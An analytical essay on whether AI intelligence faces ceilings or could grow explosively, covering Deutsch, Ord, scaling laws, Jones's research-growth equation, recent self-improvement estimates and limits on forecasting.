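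Deutsch's argument starts from a principle in the theory of computation. As an essay from the Oxford Martin School puts it, a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object as closely as we like, "provided it is given enough time and memory". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, Deutsch argues that brains are general-purpose computers too. Other hardware can therefore beat them only on speed and memory, and people can add to both. He also considers whether some minds might have a special organ for concepts that we lack. Such an organ would work by sending signals to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it.

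The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that humans may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers will help us overcome it, as pencil and paper already have. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world has no explanation, which he considers close to believing in the supernatural.

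That last step is too quick, because something can have an explanation that only some minds can grasp. Quantum theory explains the world a chimpanzee lives in, but a chimpanzee can't understand it. Deutsch would say that people, unlike chimpanzees, have made a jump to universality. But one participant in the discussion points out that we couldn't easily tell if we hadn't, because we would never have thought of any ideas that humans can't think of.

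Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, raises a different problem by citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether these adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, the difference must be in their "software", meaning what they have learned and wanted to learn. He gives the example of his own relatives, who learned languages they had never meant to speak once they had to emigrate.

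Patel answers that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggests that parents may unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share. Nobody has identified this trait, and genes that affect the brain are a simpler explanation. In any case, if so many people never acquire the software for everyday paperwork, what a mind could understand in principle is a poor guide to what it will understand.

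A person can work through a program by hand without understanding it. One participant in the discussion thinks that with good teaching, he could have carried out every step of an advanced piece of mathematics in kindergarten, but he wouldn't have known what it was for or been able to work it out again if he forgot it. He accepts that a person who slowly merged with better hardware might come to understand anything, but that person still couldn't explain it to the rest of us.

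### Possible in principle and possible in a lifetime

Deutsch accepts that some problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 30 cities there are about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> routes. A computer that checked a trillion routes every second would need roughly ten times the age of the universe to check them all.

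A better method helps far more here than a faster computer. A method published in 1962 finds the best path through each smaller group of cities, then saves and reuses it. It needs about a trillion steps for 30 cities, so the same computer finishes in about a second.

Deutsch could say that the difference is knowledge, since anyone can learn the newer method, but somebody had to find that method first. A mind that found such methods far more often than we do would have what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, even if we could follow all of its ideas, because it would do things that people can't do in practice.

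*Superintelligence 5* mentions specialised mental equipment as another possible source of quality. People recognise faces at a glance because a large part of the brain specialises in vision, but they have to do algebra slowly, using general reasoning. A machine could have equipment for algebra, programming or chemistry that is as powerful as our visual system.

Deutsch's argument therefore allows a very large gap between people and machines, as long as people could eventually close it. He also thinks knowledge can keep growing without limit, for people as well as for AI, so his argument doesn't support a ceiling on intelligence.

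### Ord's kinds of ceiling

Ord lists several places where the growth of an AI's intelligence might stop:

| Kind of limit | Why growth might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose a game that favours the other side, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one star out of 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to others is slow |
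| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may not be the best use of a given amount of computing power |
| Training data | The available data leave out a lot, including knowledge that people never put into words |
| Earlier stalls | The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it sooner |

A self-improving AI might stop improving well below the limits of intelligence itself, and two AIs that improved themselves in different ways might stop at different levels. People who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume it will reach those limits, and so treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

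Most of these limits have no connection with human ability, so it would be a coincidence if the best possible silicon chip could support a mind just as capable as ours. The most likely exception is training data, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a system that only imitates people might level off near the best of them. Developers partly avoid this by rewarding models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks progress may level off where no such check exists. That would be a limit of this training method, and other methods might not have it.

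It is also hard to see a ceiling coming. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off:

growth rate = *kA* × (1 − *A*/*K*)

Here *A* is capability, *K* is the ceiling and *k* sets the initial speed. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, capability can rise tenfold and still grow at 99 per cent of the speed it would have without a ceiling. At half the ceiling, it grows at half the speed it would have without one. A steady trend is therefore evidence against a nearby ceiling, but almost no evidence for or against a distant one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before is mild evidence that there is no ceiling at the human level, though the strength of that evidence depends on how much capability a point on the index represents.

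### Physical limits and a 20-watt brain

Physics does set limits on computing, but the brain is a long way from them. It runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain has very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries something like one signal a second. Sharing 20 watts among them gives these figures:

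| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, physical minimum | 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> |
| One signal across a synapse | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| One operation on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 | about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |

So a signal in the brain uses between 7 million and 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A signal probably does more than erase one bit, but even if it did the work of a thousand erasures, the brain would still use thousands of times more energy than physics requires. The H100 is no more efficient, so chips are also far from the limit. In theory, designers could get below Landauer's minimum by building computers that erase almost nothing.

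Speed leaves just as much room for improvement on the human brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, according to a passage from Bostrom in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*. By his comparison in *Superintelligence 5*, electronic parts can be ten million times faster and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Faster signals also allow a computer to be much larger than a brain. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer as wide as a small country could pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

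The ultimate physical limits on computing speed are too high to matter much in practice. Quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, and reaching that limit would require converting all of its mass into energy, about as much as a 21-megaton hydrogen bomb releases.

These numbers show that machines could have far more speed, memory and parts than a brain, but not how much more intelligent the extra hardware would make them. If Chollet is right about the conversion ratio, a machine with a million times our computing power would process far more information but learn little more from each piece.

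### What brains and people's differences show

Most of the limits on our brains have nothing to do with thinking. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. The brain also uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, which our ancestors had to get from the food they found. And natural selection favoured people who raised children, whether or not they could do physics. It would be surprising if these pressures had happened to stop human intelligence at the highest level possible.

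Bostrom goes further, writing in a passage on organism.earth that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we were the first to do it. If intelligence rose slowly over millions of years, the first species to cross the threshold would be only just above it, and the few hundred generations since farming began are too few for evolution to have taken us much further. "Stupidest possible" is an exaggeration, since our ancestors may have been intelligent enough long before the climate or their numbers allowed farming. But he is right that being the most intelligent species on Earth is not evidence that we are near a maximum.

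Differences between people are harder to learn from. Einstein's brain was much like anyone else's, which suggests that small physical changes can make a large difference to what a mind achieves. Some people infer that AI will pass quickly from ordinary human ability to genius and beyond.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this doesn't follow. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix. Someone building a car from scratch, whose car now goes two miles an hour, might need two centuries to match the fast ones, because the broken car already contains nearly all the design work. The smartest people may likewise be better-built copies of the same design, with fewer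 harmful mutations. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of a dead brain years ago without then improving rapidly.

If Grace is right, we can learn little from the cleverest people who have ever lived about what a better design could do. They may not even show the most that the existing design can do. Suppose there are 1,000 places in the genome where a person has a one in ten chance of carrying a harmful variant, and each variant lowers intelligence by the same small amount. The average person would carry 100. Even the luckiest of eight billion people would carry about 45, so someone with none would surpass the luckiest person by nearly as much as the luckiest person surpasses the average. This assumes that the benefits of removing variants keep adding up, which nobody has tested.

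IQ scores can't show whether the smartest people are close to a ceiling. If they were, we would expect many of them to bunch together just below it. But psychologists convert test results into IQ scores in a way that produces a bell curve however the underlying abilities are distributed, so any bunching would not appear in the scores.

Patel mentions a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ. That accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences in IQ between people, but it is a little more evidence for the idea that skull size limits human intelligence.

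### Whether we could follow a mind above us

A mind could have limits and still be impossible for us to understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so no player could do better in these positions. Yet some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can't explain most of them.

We might also be able to understand something that a far more capable mind produced. Nobody in the sixteenth century could have invented a nuclear bomb, but a gunsmith of that time could probably learn how one works, given good textbooks and several years. His understanding would still not help an army that had to face one.

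The chess positions may also make superhuman thinking look stranger than it would usually be. Computers solved them by checking every possibility, which takes more computation than insight. That wouldn't work for a problem like drug design, because there are far too many possible molecules. A machine would have to narrow them down using general ideas about which kinds of molecule work, and it might be able to explain those ideas to a chemist.

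## What each further gain costs, and the comparison with intergalactic travel

No law of physics prevents machines from having far more speed and memory than a brain. Some critics reply that no law of physics prevents a trip to another galaxy either. The Greek philosopher Democritus, who thought the world consisted of atoms moving through empty space, might have concluded that such a trip was possible, but he had no grounds for predicting that anyone would make it. Step by step, the argument runs:

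1. Physics permits intergalactic travel, but the cost and the engineering may rule it out.
2. Physics also permits minds far above ours.
3. So cost and engineering may rule out those minds too.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence merely because it is physically possible. But the conclusion is only about what may happen, and the argument gives no reason to think that minds far more intelligent than ours would require a lot of resources.

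For travel we do have a reason, because we know the distance. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. The Voyager 1 probe, which moves at about 17 kilometres a second, would take about 44 billion years to get there, more than three times the age of the universe. Nobody can do this calculation for superintelligence, because nobody knows how far away it is.

Partial success is also worth more in AI than in intergalactic travel. A probe that has covered one per cent of the distance to Andromeda has earned nothing, whereas a machine slightly better than chemists at chemistry can earn money for its builders and may help them design the next machine. Some versions of the comparison are about the most powerful minds that physics allows, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't have to come close to that limit, so we might build it even if we never reach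 the limit.

Even the premise about travel is open to dispute. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that a civilisation able to capture most of the sun's energy could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach, using only about six hours of the sun's output. Their plan assumes very advanced automation, so it doesn't show that we could travel that far with modest resources. But it suggests that something can seem to need an impossible amount of resources mainly because we are imagining today's methods.

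In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) suggests that old civilisations may be able to colonise whole galaxies but have no incentive to. Well-being tends to rise with the logarithm of material resources, so a society that already has plenty would gain little from another million stars. Vallstrom doesn't extend this argument about motives to intelligence, and he thinks superintelligent AI is probably feasible.

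The comparison therefore leaves the main question open, which is how quickly the cost of each gain in intelligence rises.

### The cost of halving an error

One estimate comes from language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the error in these predictions falls as computing power rises, roughly as follows:

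error = constant × compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

To halve the error, compute<sup>0.05</sup> has to double, so computing power must grow by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Halving the error again takes another factor of a million.

This would be a practical ceiling if computing power stayed the same, but at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a millionfold increase takes six years. Chips and power stations cost money, so growth can't continue at that rate forever. The formula is therefore a reason to expect progress to slow if investment slows.

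Part of the error is also irreducible, because no model can predict with certainty which of several suitable words a writer chose. If two-thirds of the error were irreducible, no amount of computing power could halve the total, although a model might get close to the best possible prediction.

Forecasts based only on computing power can also miss cheaper ways to improve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a projection in which a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80 per cent of a test and a trillion-dollar version only 90 per cent. Users had already exceeded 90 per cent by finding better ways to use existing models.

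The term "diminishing returns" is a poor guide to how much each further gain requires. Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if they grow more slowly than every root of the input (the square root, the cube root and so on), as logarithms do. If we define accuracy as 1 divided by the error, then in Kaplan's formula it grows as the twentieth root of computing power. These returns are not diminishing by Vallstrom's definition, even though doubling accuracy takes about a million times the computing power.

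### Hard problems

Some critics infer from computer science that costs must rise too steeply for AI to matter much. The writer Gwern sets out their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Most tasks that need intelligence are of kinds that become extremely hard as they get larger.
2. So even the best problem-solver can handle only slightly larger tasks than the others can.
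3. Handling slightly larger tasks brings only slightly larger rewards.
4. Slightly larger rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
5. So AI will have only small consequences in the long run.

Gwern rejects every premise. The first premise usually concerns exact solutions to the worst cases, which people seldom need. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company with a route that close to the shortest would gain almost nothing from finding the perfect one.

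The second premise leaves out differences in speed. Two solvers can face the same steep rise in difficulty, but one that runs thousands of times faster can get much further before the difficulty stops it. One objection to the third premise is that a small advantage can decide a contest. By Gwern's figures, the chess program Komodo would win about 94 per cent of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Small advantages can also compound, which undermines the fourth premise.

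Gwern accepts that returns diminish in nature. A mouse has about 71 million neurons and a fly about 250,000, but it is hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times as intelligent. People have 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but people have been to the Moon and driven many other species to extinction.

These replies defeat the general argument, but they don't show that designing better minds is easy. Approximation helps with planning delivery routes because a nearly perfect route is nearly as good as a perfect one, but it doesn't help with breaking a well-designed code, because a nearly correct key won't decrypt the message. We would have to find out whether AI design is more like route planning or codebreaking.

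In a passage that Gwern quotes, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then do twice as much design work, but the mind it designed would be only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 per cent of the AI's own level. Gwern answers that the AI could simply copy itself, which gives 100 per cent with almost no effort. Naam's model ignores the work already done on the existing mind, which a designer only has to improve.

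### When each machine designs the next

In 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten proposed a model that does start from the existing machine. On the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he supposed that a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Over a time *T*, intelligence then grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. For example, a machine at level 10 might improve by 1 unit a year, a machine at level 1,000 by 3 units, and a machine at level 1,000,000 by 6.

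Felten's evidence is that chess programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. He finds it "very plausible" that designing machines has similar returns. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. If the ability to design machines behaves like those odds rather than like the rating, the same record would suggest exponential growth. Felten is still right that Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion unquestionable.

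Chalmers's condition for an explosion is a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose people can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. Under the thesis, that machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than people could, so intelligence rises from 1 to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, and keeps compounding. If each increase in the designer's intelligence yields only half as large an increase in the design's, the gains keep halving, as in Walsh's series, and the machines level off about 21 per cent above human intelligence.

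In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the general question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind's thinking improves when it uses that thinking to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1.

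Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- If *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each equal improvement costs many times more than the last, and even millions of brilliant machines get little more done than one.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing by reinvesting its gains.
- If *k* is well above 1, an AI improves its own software and hardware quickly and leaves people far behind.

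A simple calculation shows how self-improvement can fizzle. Suppose the gain from an amount of work *w* is the natural logarithm of *w*, and the AI puts the gain back into the work. Starting from 1,000 units of work, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.

Yudkowsky doubts that intelligence is like this, because evolution doesn't seem to have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this is very oversimplified. It is also evidence only about minds up to our level, and it assumes the two steps were comparable in size.

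The philosopher David Thorstad makes the case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth is an unusual prediction that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also points to fields in which exponentially more computing power has brought only steady improvement, and to bottlenecks, since a process can't go faster than its slowest essential step. His best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find, an effect economists have measured. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

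Yet chips continued to improve exponentially during those decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. Rising difficulty slows progress only when research effort doesn't keep up. If AI systems do the research, progress in AI also increases research effort.

### Which exponents lead to an explosion

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

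*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. Naam argues that a million AI agents would add little on hard problems, which amounts to claiming that λ is small. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find, so percentage growth slows if the number of researchers stays fixed.

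Ord explains how recent writers get faster growth from the same equation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI researchers, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing power, and suppose they do all the research. If *A* doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation simplifies to

rate of progress = constant × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

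The table shows what different values of *r* imply if the first doubling of *A* takes one year:

| *r* | Years for each of the first four doublings | Years to grow about a thousandfold | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 75 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 3.3 | Explosive, infinite after 3.4 years |
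| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2.0 | Explosive, infinite after 2 years |

Growth is explosive if *r* is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. If λ is 0.5, a β of 0.4 gives an explosion and a β of 0.6 gives a slowdown. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the ratio λ/β, the "returns to research", with the same threshold of 1. It cites estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues that the ratio for software may be high enough for explosive growth, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

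Growth has no ceiling in any of the rows. Even the straight line eventually passes any given level, so in Jones's equation the rising difficulty of ideas can't stop progress altogether. Ord points out that this follows from the equation's simple form and that other equations do level off.

He also notes that *A* in this version measures efficiency. The equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but not necessarily in its intelligence. A vast number of researchers at today's level would be a kind of collective superintelligence if they worked well together, but the equation doesn't show whether they could produce a better mind.

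### The minimum time per cycle

The last two rows of the table reach infinity because the equation treats improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, since a person or an AI has to design, build and deploy each system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". If this time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the gains are.

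Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed is in theory infinite.

If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take a little under four years in total, and later ones take a month each. From then on, growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite, but it increases about 4,000-fold each year. A minimum doubling time therefore rules out a literal singularity but does little, on its own, to rule out what most people would call an explosion.

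Fermi's reactor shows how much the waiting time matters. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In AI, cycles differ enormously in length. Ord estimates that developing the next generation of chip-making machines takes decades, while improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that manages its work, but it would probably soon run out of improvements unless the model itself also improved. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, become exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

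### The evidence from 2026

Garicano and Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last. We would expect this if the unit is a point on the Epoch index, so it need not mean that returns are running out. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), index scores have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope used in the paper implies that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so each further point takes about a sixth more effective compute than the one before, at every level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the index would rise by about 15 points a year, even though each point needed more compute than the last.

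Whether AI can pay this rising price by itself depends on how much each point helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- **Research to efficiency.** They estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and that research inputs also triple. So 1 per cent more research yields about 1 per cent more efficiency.
- **Efficiency to capability.** They estimate that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
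- **Capability back to research.** This is the least certain of the three. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, since 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The product is then about 0.6, so improvements would die out if companies stopped adding people and computers. If the figure stayed at 9 per cent, the loop would still eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast as outside inputs alone would.

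This conclusion is fragile, however. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that estimate lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so a 9 per cent gain is more than enough. The return may also be rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean AI has become more useful for research, but it could also mean that research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes.

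Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to predicting an explosion, with a model that separates the number of AI researchers from what they can do. The simplest models imply that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, an explosion with fixed staff and computers requires returns above 1 for both efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the computers can run, and capability, which determines how many research tasks those researchers can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

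He estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

We shouldn't read the 49 per cent as the odds of an explosion, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the tightest constraint. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. If experiments are that important, adding AI researchers without adding computers would help much less than the model implies. The capability estimate also relies on METR's time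 horizons, whose units are uneven.

The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both put the process near its threshold, and in both the result depends on how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The newer papers suggest this is possible but far from established.

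METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is the most direct sign of acceleration. If index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and each point still requires the same proportional increase as before, then effective compute has grown roughly eightyfold in the time it used to grow tenfold. Either Anthropic's effective compute has been growing at something like that rate, or each point now requires a smaller increase. Neither possibility fits well with the claim that the inputs required are already growing faster than the gains, at least at that company. But the estimate covers a short period, and we can't tell from it alone whether the acceleration would continue without more chips and staff.

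An acceleration can also be temporary or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two parts that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI reduces the computing power one part needs to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the whole algorithm becomes only twice as efficient. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but not at work that is harder to check.

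### What would show that costs are outrunning gains

Rising spending doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the cost per point rises in all of these models, including those that end in an explosion. Nor is it ruled out when scores level off on a single benchmark, since a score can't go above 100 per cent.

Better evidence would come from comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of all research inputs, including staff, experiments and computing power. Suppose inputs started growing tenfold a year while efficiency still only tripled. The return to research would fall from about 1 to about 0.5, and each gain in AI would have to help research about twice as much to keep the loop going. The gap would have to last for some time to count as evidence, because new staff and computers don't produce results immediately.

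Outsiders can't yet make this comparison. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI researchers, and they ask the companies to publish it. They also suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

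Ord would also have companies report the length of each training cycle. If cycles stopped getting shorter and each one brought a smaller percentage gain than the last, growth would be slower than exponential, whatever companies were spending. He warns that a few years of such data wouldn't be enough to predict what happens later, because a process can slow for a while and then speed up again.

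## Forecasting and persuasion, where people may already be near the limit

Even if companies can afford to keep making AI more capable, the gains bring little on tasks that people already do about as well as possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks are like this.

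They accept that machines far outdo people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which most real work doesn't require. When speed is needed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. They argue that in many other tasks, much of the error comes from chance, and trained people are already close to the lowest error possible.

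They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the wording needs care, because people have well-known minor weaknesses. Forecasters are often badly calibrated (events they call 90 per cent likely might happen only 70 per cent of the time), and persuaders run out of patience. If an AI did better only because it was better calibrated or more patient, it isn't clear whether the predictions would have failed.

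Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who act with its help. Like Chollet's claim about tools, this sets no limit on AI if the tools include the AI itself. The predictions are more interesting because they compare AI with humans who have only simple tools.

### What makes an error irreducible

Suppose the home team wins 60 per cent of the matches in some league. We score a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a home win as 1 and anything else as 0. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Someone who always says 0.6 scores

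0.6 × (1 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup> + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup> = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

No other fixed forecast does better. A genius who knew only which team was at home would also score 0.24, barely better than tossing a coin.

Now suppose forecasters can use an injury report to divide the matches into two equal groups. The home team wins 90 per cent of the time in one group and 30 per cent in the other, so the overall rate is still 60 per cent. A forecaster who uses the report to forecast 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second scores 0.09 and 0.21, for an average of 0.15. The error of 0.24 was therefore irreducible only for forecasters who hadn't read the report.

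So whether people are near the irreducible error depends on what information they have. A forecaster with secret information could do better. It is harder to say how much better someone could do with public information, because no person has time to read most of it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives two examples from recent competitions. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board and checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster thinks an AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. If he is right, an AI could beat people at forecasting without being any better at reasoning from a given set of facts.

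### Chaos and long-range plans

Some information can't be obtained with any reasonable effort. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that this limits what intelligence can do over long periods. Small uncertainties grow because so many people and events affect one another. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule, such as assuming an average year. Extra skill helps mostly on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but still possible to forecast. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, calls this range the "Goldilocks zone".

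A simple calculation shows how chaos limits forecasts. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1:

| Error at the start | Days until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 30 |

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by about ten days, however accurate the measurements already were. The returns to accuracy therefore diminish severely, although there is no ceiling on how far ahead a forecast can reach.

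Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer may well dominate a human one, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any. A company with a human boss and AI engineers could therefore compete with a company run entirely by AI.

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, yet earned a third as much as the chief executives. Barak and Edelman say that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

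This is weak evidence. A board also wants experience, contacts and an interest in the work, and few of the highest scorers will have all three. In the same data, chief executives' average scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, which is what we would expect if intelligence were worth more in bigger jobs. We can't tell from averages for whole occupations how much better a particular chief executive would do with a higher score.

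Long-range success may not need long-range forecasts either. An investor who earns 1 per cent a week more than a rival will be about 177 times ahead after ten years, without ever forecasting more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI tools would have the same short-range advantages. Their argument then depends on people keeping control of those tools as well as on chaos.

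One reader of Barak and Edelman's post objected that they have to show that no long-range strategy would work, while an AI needs only one that does. But the AI would also have to recognise that strategy in advance, and chaos makes this difficult.

Nobody has tested their claim by letting an AI run a large company for ten years, but research on human forecasters suggests that skill still helps in predicting events most of a year ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues that compared ordinary forecasters with "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as the others did 60 days ahead. If errors in political forecasts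 doubled every day, superforecasters would have needed impossibly better information to forecast 240 days further. Political events may be unpredictable for other reasons, but they don't seem to follow the pattern in the table.

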